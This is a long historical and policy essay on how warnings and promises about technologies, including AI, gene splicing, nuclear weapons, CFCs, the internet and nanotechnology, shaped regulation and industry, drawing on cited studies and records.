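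The case for restraint depends on the estimated value of racing alone. If that value is 3.5, restraint is best only while the chance that the other side races is below 20%. If it is just 2, because the winner might lose control of its own AI, the limit rises to 50%. Warnings about losing control can therefore make restraint more attractive, while claims about the technology's power make it less so, and the two often appear in the same essay. A government that believes the winner's advantage would be permanent might also be tempted to attack before its rival wins. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate its dangers but are also less likely to start a war over it.

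The game's numbers are invented. Real governments make many decisions over several years while watching each other, which gives them chances to build trust that the game leaves out. Governments are also divided internally, and companies make many of the decisions.

### Two ideas of AI in one law

Boine's European case concerns beliefs about AI itself. When the European Commission began work on the AI Act around 2020, most of the AI scandals in the news involved software that sorted people. Amazon had built a recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The Dutch tax authority, using fraud-detection software, had wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. Officials therefore thought of AI as a product that helps make decisions and may discriminate. Their draft placed its strictest duties on particular uses, such as hiring, credit scoring,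 policing and asylum decisions.

ChatGPT did not fit that draft because it had no single purpose. Legislators had to write rules for such systems quickly, with little evidence of the harm these systems caused. According to Boine, legislators turned to AI safety researchers, who had followed OpenAI for years and thought of AI as a general ability that grows with scale. OpenAI researchers had reported in 2020 that language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computation. If ability grows with computation and danger grows with ability, then computation can serve as a measure of danger. The Act accordingly presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess risks, test the model against attack and report serious incidents.

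Boine writes that the two ideas of AI are "not necessarily incompatible" and concern different harms, which is a better description than her earlier claim that they are incompatible. A hiring tool can discriminate after very little training, and a giant model can be dangerous even if it is never used in hiring, so one law can sensibly cover both. The problem is systems that match neither idea. Boine's example is companion chatbots, such as those of Character.AI, which a 14-year-old boy had used before he killed himself. These chatbots may need too little computation to reach the threshold, and companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act does ban AI that exploits a person's age in ways likely to cause serious harm, but that is harder to prove than the size of a model.

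Her account of how the threshold entered the law is plausible but thinly documented, because she cites no record of the consultations. Officials may also have liked counting operations because developers can estimate the number before training begins.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 changed the timetable more than the underlying ideas. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. They also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. Companies therefore had to comply with the general-purpose model rules, which legislators added late and based on the safety researchers' idea of AI, years before most of the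 rules on biased decisions for which the law was originally written.

### Companies founded on a warning

Critics say that warnings about powerful AI helped create the companies now building it, which would be a more uncomfortable case of self-fulfilment.

Good evidence connects all three of the best-known laboratories to fears about AI. Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, said in a 2011 interview on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Demis Hassabis had met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a conference organised by the institute now called MIRI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that people almost certainly could not stop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Musk, who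 had called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, as Bareis and colleagues recall, helped found OpenAI before the end of 2015. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had spent years funding work on existential risk, led their first investment round in 2021.

In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He may have been teasing one of his fiercest critics, but the claim fits the other evidence.

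Some critics also suspect that the talk of danger was a sales technique. Bareis and colleagues argue that alarming claims about AI bring the people who make them attention, political power and venture capital. Altman did appeal to fear when seeking money at least once. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. But Boine argues that most of OpenAI's early staff sincerely believed in its mission, and private emails about the danger are hard to explain as publicity. The charge that warnings created the companies does not depend on the founders' bad faith, and it is more troubling if they were sincere.

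The companies' main defence is that someone would have built powerful AI anyway, so it was better for people who took the danger seriously to be among the leaders. OpenAI's 2018 charter said the organisation had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. Anthropic has argued that researchers need access to the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Altman and Amodei make a similar argument about countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that both think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

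Part of this defence is convincing. Google had started a deep-learning group in 2011 and Facebook opened its own laboratory in 2013, both for commercial reasons, so AI would have advanced without the warnings. The warnings more plausibly affected how soon companies began to aim for AGI and who led them. But every new founder can argue that a rival will build AGI anyway. In terms of the game, each founder assumes that the other side is almost certain to race, and each new company makes that assumption more accurate for the next. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and Anthropic's founders then feared OpenAI's direction. Ó hÉigeartaigh's article title describes the result: *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

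In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing rival models, and OpenAI's president and Anthropic had funded opposite sides in an election.

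## When warnings led to limits: gene splicing, nuclear arms and ozone

Fears about AI helped to create the companies that now compete to build it. Some earlier warnings led to limits instead, and people who want to restrain AI often cite three of them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, in 1974 biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A limit can follow a warning for other reasons, however, and four questions help to judge how much the warning contributed:

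1. Who had to be persuaded?
2. What did the people giving the warning tell them?
3. What else pushed in the same direction, such as money, rivalry or an accident?
4. What evidence separates the effect of the warning from the effect of everything else?

Nobody can rerun history without the warning to see what difference it made, so the best substitute is to compare people who heard the same warning but faced different costs or opponents.

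Famous successes are also a biased sample. Suppose campaigners have sought limits on 100 technologies and won ten times, and scientists wrote public letters in nine of the ten successes and 81 of the 90 failures. The share is 90% in both groups, so the letters made no visible difference, but someone who looked only at the successes might think they were essential. Researchers should therefore compare the successes with failures such as the 1946 attempt to control nuclear weapons. A limit also doesn't prove that the danger was real, as the history of gene splicing shows.

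### A pause among colleagues

In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to an experiment Berg was planning. Berg wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Cobb (2025) writes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed the objection at first, then talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment some months later.

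By 1973 other researchers had spliced a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* and shown that it still worked there. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers of *recombinant DNA*, meaning DNA joined from different organisms, and the Academy turned to Berg. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) responded with a letter in *Science* on 26 July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked for an international meeting and for safety guidelines from the National Institutes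 of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research.

Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The companies that received the 2023 AI pause letter did not pause. The difference probably has more to do with the biologists' circumstances than with how well either group wrote. Only a small number of biologists could do the experiments in 1974. Many of them knew each other and depended on the same funder, and nobody had a product to sell yet. The signatories of the 1974 letter included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique and had as much to lose from a delay as anyone. The request was also narrow enough for a biologist to know whether it covered her own work.

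About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers wear laboratory coats and don't eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they work behind airlocks, shower on leaving and filter or burn the exhaust air. The scientists put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

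The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by their physical barriers and bacteria from EK1 to EK3 by how poorly they survived outside the lab. On average, only one EK2 bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive in the environment. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so a spill might still leave 10,000 alive. The guidelines relied on both weakened bacteria and physical barriers.

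### Cambridge and Congress

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a long-standing opponent of the university, asked why such work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that Vellucci and his allies shifted the debate from research policy to public health, over which American cities have broad powers. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. It later extended the halt by three more months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

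The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. In December 1976 the board recommended that the research continue under somewhat stricter rules than those of the NIH. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the council agreed in February 1977, banning only P4 work and rejecting a complete ban that Vellucci had proposed. The scientists had never planned to consult these residents, who reached a conclusion close to their own. The National Library of Medicine says that no federal, state or local controls became law in the 1970s, but the Cambridge ordinance was a local control that became law in that decade.

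Congress came close to passing a law too. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near-consensus that some federal legislation would follow. Members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed, partly because the experts had changed their advice. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that several of the scientists who first raised the alarm now thought new findings had shown the work to be safe, and were lobbying against the strictest bill, sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, regretted supporting the pause and campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

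Universities wanted a federal law that would override local rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* described how Harvard hired a lobbyist and joined a group called "Friends of DNA" to press for one. Much of the AI industry makes the same demand for preemption today. The universities' effort failed when Congress passed nothing. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the legislation died in a House committee partly because two chairmen disliked each other.

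The NIH relaxed its guidelines from January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm. Scientists had wanted to do their experiments all along, so self-interest alone cannot explain why many favoured caution in 1974 but opposed a law in 1977. By 1977 they had better evidence about the risk, but they also faced legal penalties for the first time, and the record does not show how much each mattered. Later experience supports their reading of the evidence. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that three decades of the research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic disease, although the rules were looser for most of that time than in 1976.

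### What the organisers left out

Critics of Asilomar say that its organisers kept control of the technology by limiting the agenda. David Baltimore opened the meeting by calling recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then ruled biological warfare out of the discussion. One working group had drafted a call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers left it out of the statement they put to the conference. Berg proposed a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available. Cobb adds that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make genetically altered weapons.

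The possible alteration of human beings, central to debate at the start of the decade, also received less attention after Asilomar. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that arguments turned to escaped microbes and to who should regulate research. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy says the meeting reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules for a controversial technology. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, likewise thinks the meeting's legacy is scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule.

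Berg provided the best evidence for this criticism. He later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*. Scientists were therefore cautious because they feared outside control as well as infection. If they meant to prevent such control by restricting themselves, the plan partly backfired, because their letter alarmed people who would otherwise not have heard of the research. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), who had directed the NIH during the dispute, wrote that the scientists' self-imposed restrictions had endangered the freedom their work depended on.

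A wider agenda might also have produced no agreement at all. A stronger statement on weapons would probably not have stopped Moscow, which continued its weapons programme after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. The case for involving the public is stronger on laboratory safety, where Cambridge tried it. In 1980 the young biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge over neighbouring cities partly because, one of its executives said, "the battle has been fought" there. It then helped write clearer rules for industrial work. Genetics Institute had tried Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up after 200 residents came to question its plans. Scheffler counts ninety communities around Boston with their own regulations by 2024, in what had become the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, so the rules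 may not have caused the growth, but they clearly didn't prevent it.

Vellucci eventually welcomed the industry too. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that in 1982 the mayor promised to "roast" him at a public hearing but told him privately that he wanted the company's jobs and taxes.

### Nuclear control and the test ban

Scientists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned in 1945 and 1946 for international control of it. They told politicians and the public that there was no defence against the bomb and that the secret of making it would not last, so other countries would soon build their own. American officials took the argument seriously. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to write, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous nuclear plants.

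On 14 June Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. Violators would face punishment that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and his scientists tested one in 1949.

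The same scientists won a different campaign that year, for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy inside the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian commission. The scientists were equally famous and equally alarmed in both campaigns, but Congress could decide this one alone, whereas the campaign that failed needed Soviet agreement. Better arguments in Washington would not have changed Stalin's mind, though a different American offer might have tested his position.

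The next campaign, against nuclear testing, concerned an injury people could picture. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered radioactive fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists then warned about strontium-90, a product of the explosions that passes from grass to milk to children's bones because the body treats it like calcium. Researchers in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure it. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and in November 1961 the new group Women Strike for Peace organised protests across the United States.

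On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left them free to test underground. The treaty stopped the explosions that spread most of the fallout, so its terms look like a victory for the campaign against fallout. But they also match what each side could check without letting in inspectors, because distant instruments could detect a blast in the air more reliably than one underground. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on inspections for a complete ban.

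The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both hoped to make it harder for other countries, especially China, to develop bombs. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave much of the credit for the treaty to Pauling, Women Strike for Peace and other campaigners. He was in a position to know, though he shared their aim. Fear of fallout had been widespread for years before the crisis, so it was probably not enough by itself. Protest had made a ban attractive before the crisis made it urgent, and leaders then chose the version that restricted their armed forces least. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

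### The freeze and *The Day After*

In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze in May 1983. President Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in the 1984 election.

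Campaigners had high hopes for *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), though another estimate is only that the audience exceeded 80 million. That evening, researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film. *Before and after the day after* reports that the film did not transform views on defence or nuclear war, and that no new movement followed. The one surprise was that support for Reagan rose.

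A survey on the night of the broadcast can miss slower or subtler changes. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports a survey of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. It asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent it. The paper concludes that reports of the opinion polls had given the wrong impression. In a separate comparison of students, viewers felt somewhat more negative about nuclear weapons after the film. These findings are compatible if the film made the danger more vivid without changing what people wanted the government to do, since most viewers presumably opposed nuclear war already.

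President Reagan watched the film at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film and other events of that autumn led to a stark reversal in his rhetoric and policy. The diary entry is good evidence of Reagan's mood but much weaker evidence of a change in policy, because it also concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. Soviet forces had also shot down a Korean airliner in September, and Reagan received a sobering briefing on American war plans that autumn.

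The terms of the treaty that followed are even harder to attribute to the film. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had offered to give up the longer-range missiles in this class in November 1981, two years before *The Day After*, if the Soviets did the same. Gorbachev's predecessors, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, did not accept. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks three days after the broadcast, as American missiles began to arrive in West Germany.

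After taking power in March 1985, Gorbachev at first insisted that any agreement must also limit Reagan's planned missile defences, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. Military spending was hurting the Soviet economy, and the Chernobyl disaster had shown him radioactive contamination up close. He had also heard others argue for dropping the condition, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who did so publicly in Moscow two weeks earlier. Persuasion may therefore have mattered most in the advice that reached Gorbachev, which American polls could not measure.

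Reagan's supporters argue instead that the new American missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Brezhnev never faced those missiles in place, and Andropov faced them only for his last few months, so comparing Gorbachev with these two leaders cannot cleanly separate his influence from the missiles' effect. Chernenko, however, faced them for more than a year without agreeing, which suggests that Gorbachev mattered. The freeze movement may have made Reagan keener to be seen negotiating, but it did not set the terms.

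### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are stable and do not burn or poison people. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability made them dangerous. The gases would last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms (Cl). Each atom would then attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

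Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second step unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

Nobody had yet measured any such loss, but NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* recounts that the manufacturer Johnson Wax and the state of Oregon gave up CFC spray cans soon after the warning, while Du Pont, the largest CFC producer, denied there was a problem. By October 1978 the United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Consumers could easily switch to pumps or other propellants. Meanwhile, manufacturers used more CFCs for cooling, foam and cleaning electronics, and by 1984 production had passed its pre-ban level. The same warning thus had very different results depending on how hard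 it was to give up CFCs.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. The discovery of this "hole" drew political attention to ozone loss, much as an accident might have. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required wealthy countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. After they did, governments strengthened the agreement in 1990 and 1992 to require a complete phase-out.

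The political scientist Peter Haas gives the main credit to an epistemic community, a kind of expert network he had helped define. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) describes atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them draw up policies. Haas thinks they affected the timing and strictness of the rules by persuading individuals and taking over some of the channels through which governments made decisions.

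Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts that governments pushed industry to change but gives more weight to the companies' role, because the problem suited a technological solution and they controlled the technology. In 1986 Du Pont said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and American producers backed international limits. They had a commercial reason to do so, because a lawsuit by environmentalists had forced the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide whether to tighten domestic rules, and an international agreement would also bind their foreign competitors.

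The expected balance of costs and benefits was also unusually favourable. The EPA estimated that the protocol would bring the United States more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. Even if no other country took part, the estimated benefits exceeded $1 trillion. In the game of racing and restraint between two governments, this is a case where restraint is the better choice whatever the other side does, so the United States did not have to trust other countries to take part.

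The expert network and the favourable costs are connected, because the estimates of the benefits came from the scientists' own models. Without Molina and Rowland's work, the EPA would have had no basis for estimating skin cancers from ozone loss, and Du Pont would have had no reason to replace a profitable product. But governments with the same science reached different conclusions. Britain and France, which had large CFC exporters, resisted deep cuts that the United States supported.

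The later dispute over methyl bromide is the best test of how much substitutes mattered, because the treaty, the scientific panels and the basic argument were the same as for CFCs. Farmers use the gas to kill pests in soil, but it also destroys ozone, and wealthy countries promised to stop most uses by 2005. The experts could put the chemical on the agenda, but they could not make it cheap to abandon. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no equally good alternative, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for years after the deadline.

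| Case | Who had to be persuaded | What they were told | What else pushed the same way | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–79 | A small group of biologists, then the NIH and local councils | Altered bacteria might spread disease | Dependence on NIH grants; fear of outside regulation; no products to protect | Little: the pause came before any recorded harm, but Berg admitted the fear of regulation |
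| International nuclear control, 1946 | The American and Soviet governments | There is no defence and no lasting secret | Very little; Soviet plans for a bomb and mutual distrust pushed the other way | The same scientists won civilian control at home, where no rival had to agree |
| Test ban, 1963 | Kennedy, Khrushchev and the US Senate | Fallout gets into children's bones | The Cuban missile crisis; easy verification; worry about China | Wiesner's testimony favours the campaigners; the gap between alarm and treaty suggests they needed help |
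| Freeze, film and missile treaty, 1980–87 | American voters, Reagan and the Soviet leadership | Nuclear war would destroy ordinary towns | American missiles in Europe; Soviet economic trouble; Chernobyl | Viewers' policy views barely moved; Reagan's offer came before the film; Soviet policy changed under Gorbachev |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Governments and CFC producers | CFCs destroy ozone and will cause skin cancer | Prospective substitutes; producers' wish for equal rules; benefits far above costs | Spray cans changed before other uses, and CFCs proved easier to phase out than methyl bromide |

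## When promises won or countries diverged: the internet, nanotechnology and modified crops

The test ban, the pause in gene splicing and the Montreal Protocol all followed warnings. In the 1990s, promises helped secure light regulation for the internet and a large research budget for nanotechnology. American and European governments faced the same promises and warnings about genetically modified crops, but treated the crops in nearly opposite ways. The same questions apply to each case: who had to be persuaded, what they heard, what other pressures favored the same decision, and what evidence distinguishes the effect of the message from the effect of those pressures.

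### A declaration and the law it attacked

On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which in part made it a crime to put indecent material online where children could see it. John Perry Barlow, a former rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, was in Davos for the World Economic Forum. The next day he sent an email, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* (Barlow, 1996), complaining that only five senators had opposed the act and that it threatened people with a $250,000 fine for swearing online. He attached a manifesto, *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, telling governments they had no sovereignty over the internet and promising a "civilization of the Mind" that would be fairer than theirs. Quartz titled its piece *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration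 of Independence of Cyberspace*, which is a fair summary of how people now regard the manifesto. Boing Boing (2016) notes that critics use it as a straw man as often as admirers use it for inspiration.

The act that Barlow attacked also contained the provision that did most to free internet companies. Section 230 generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users write. In 1995 a New York judge had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for an anonymous post about a brokerage firm, because it acted as a publisher by removing some offensive messages. An earlier ruling had cleared CompuServe, which did not screen posts. After these rulings, a cautious company had reason to remove nothing. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment that protected companies whether or not they removed material. The House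 passed it 420 to 4 in August 1995, six months before Barlow wrote his declaration.

The declaration therefore cannot have caused Section 230. It also did not defeat the ban on indecent material, which the Supreme Court struck down in June 1997 because it violated the constitutional right to free speech. Barlow's side contributed to that ruling through a lawsuit in which the EFF was one of the plaintiffs.

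### The people behind the story

Barlow's ideas came from a community that had been forming for almost thirty years, which the media historian Fred Turner describes in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). In 1968 Stewart Brand, its central figure, began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas for people living in communes. In 1985 he helped start the WELL, an early online discussion service, where Barlow and the writers Kevin Kelly and Howard Rheingold became regulars. This circle helped create *Wired* magazine in 1993. Student protesters of the 1960s had seen computers as instruments of the army and bureaucracy, but Brand and his friends presented them as tools of personal freedom.

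The story then gained conservative support. *That Deep Romantic Chasm* notes that many members of the group had become politically aware while protesting the Vietnam War, yet became important promoters of economic conservatism. *Wired* put Newt Gingrich, the Republican speaker of the House, on its cover. According to the Tow Center's *Optimism or Boosterism?*, early critics faulted the magazine for boosterism, and Turner thinks Kelly ran it like the host of an online conference, with little regard for the usual boundaries of journalism.

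The catastrophic-risk camp grew out of LessWrong in a similar way, with a close group of friends, a shared vocabulary and later access to politicians. But a history of one community tends to exaggerate its influence. *How the Internet Got Its Groove*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that Turner gives Brand too much importance, focuses too heavily on the American West and is selective about the role of government.

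### From a public network to private leadership

In December 1992 Al Gore, the vice president-elect, said the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and then hand them over to industry. But the Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published on 1 July 1997, gave the leading role to the private sector. The framework acknowledged that government had helped to finance the early internet but credited its expansion mainly to business. Clinton ordered federal agencies to encourage industry to regulate itself where appropriate (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

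Simon, who compared Gore's words with the framework's, calls this an "extraordinary turnabout" but denies that a political change of heart explains it. Between the two statements, the graphical web had arrived, private companies had taken over the main American network from the National Science Foundation, and investors had begun investing heavily in online businesses. Government no longer had to build the network, so the original plan had lost much of its purpose.

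Companies also had direct access to the people writing the policy. A law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), reports that 18 federal agencies produced the framework with input from many businesses and trade associations. At a conference co-sponsored by the US Chamber of Commerce, Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser in charge, described the framework as a commitment by government not to act.

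Copyright helps to separate the influence of the story of internet freedom from that of money. Barlow had argued in *Wired* in 1994 that copyright law could not survive the move to digital media. His side and the internet companies wanted much the same thing on liability and taxes, and they got it. But the film and record industries wanted more regulation of copyright, and in 1998 Congress made it illegal to break the digital locks on films and music. Congress also protected internet providers from lawsuits over their customers' copying, provided they removed material when copyright owners complained. Congress therefore followed the story of freedom on issues where no rich industry objected, but on copyright it struck a bargain between industries.

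In 2000 the European Union also protected websites from liability for illegal material they did not know about, though it had no group with political connections like those of Brand's circle. That suggests Congress might have passed something like Section 230 without the circle's influence. But on privacy, the EU had adopted a binding law in 1995, while Clinton's officials preferred self-regulation. Companies had reason to resist privacy rules in both places, so commercial interest alone does not explain the American choice. The story that government was the main threat to freedom online probably contributed to that choice, although it also fit an older American distrust of regulation.

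Later laws reversed part of the settlement. With the Digital Services Act of 2022, EU legislators abandoned the idea that internet companies could regulate themselves. The act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. But the act keeps the companies' basic protection from liability for users' posts, and their business depends on that protection.

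### Drexler's promise and his warning

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by placing atoms exactly where the designer wanted them. Assemblers could repair damaged cells and make almost anything cheaply. They could also make more assemblers, which made the idea both powerful and dangerous, and Drexler warned of the danger in the same book.

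To illustrate the danger, Drexler imagined a machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, as could each of its copies. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 2³⁶ machines, about 69 billion. He estimated that the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of raw material first. He used the name "grey goo" for self-copying machines that escaped and consumed living things. He wanted democracies to develop the technology first and prepare defences, rather than halt, because he expected other countries to continue. The founders of AI companies would later repeat this argument.

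Advocates of nanotechnology had to persuade budget officials and members of Congress, not voters, to pay for it. Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation began organising federal agencies behind a joint programme in 1996. In 1999 his group published a brochure, *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, whose title was in keeping with Drexler's vision. In January 2000 Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the California Institute of Technology, and spoke of storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube and of finding tumours only a few cells across. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from about $270 million in 2000 to about $464 million in 2001.

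Clinton's speech matched Drexler's ambition but left out his assemblers. Most of the money went to chemistry, materials science and electronics at very small scales, where researchers already had results. Microscopes that could image single atoms dated from 1981, and IBM scientists had arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name in 1989. Officials traced the field to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman rather than to Drexler, although the anthropologist Christopher Toumey found that scientists had seldom cited the lecture in its first two decades.

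### How the author lost his programme

Three months after Clinton's speech, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals or small groups cause destruction on a huge scale, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. His standing in the industry made the essay hard to dismiss. No government adopted his proposal, but he had made nanotechnology's best-known danger a problem for people seeking money for the field.

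Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, tried to remove the problem by showing that assemblers were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he made two objections:

- An assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a chemical reaction, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space.
- The atoms being moved would stick to the fingers and refuse to come off where the designer wanted them.

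Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, he pointed to ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins, as proof that molecular machines can assemble things precisely. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes and would hold reactive molecules in place mechanically. Smalley thought this ignored how chemical reactions happen. He also said Drexler and his followers had "scared our children".

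Neither man proved his case. Smalley's objections work against a simple picture of tiny hands picking up atoms, but Drexler's designs did not depend on that picture. Drexler had calculations and a biological analogy but no working machine. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such systems might eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments that could test the calculations.

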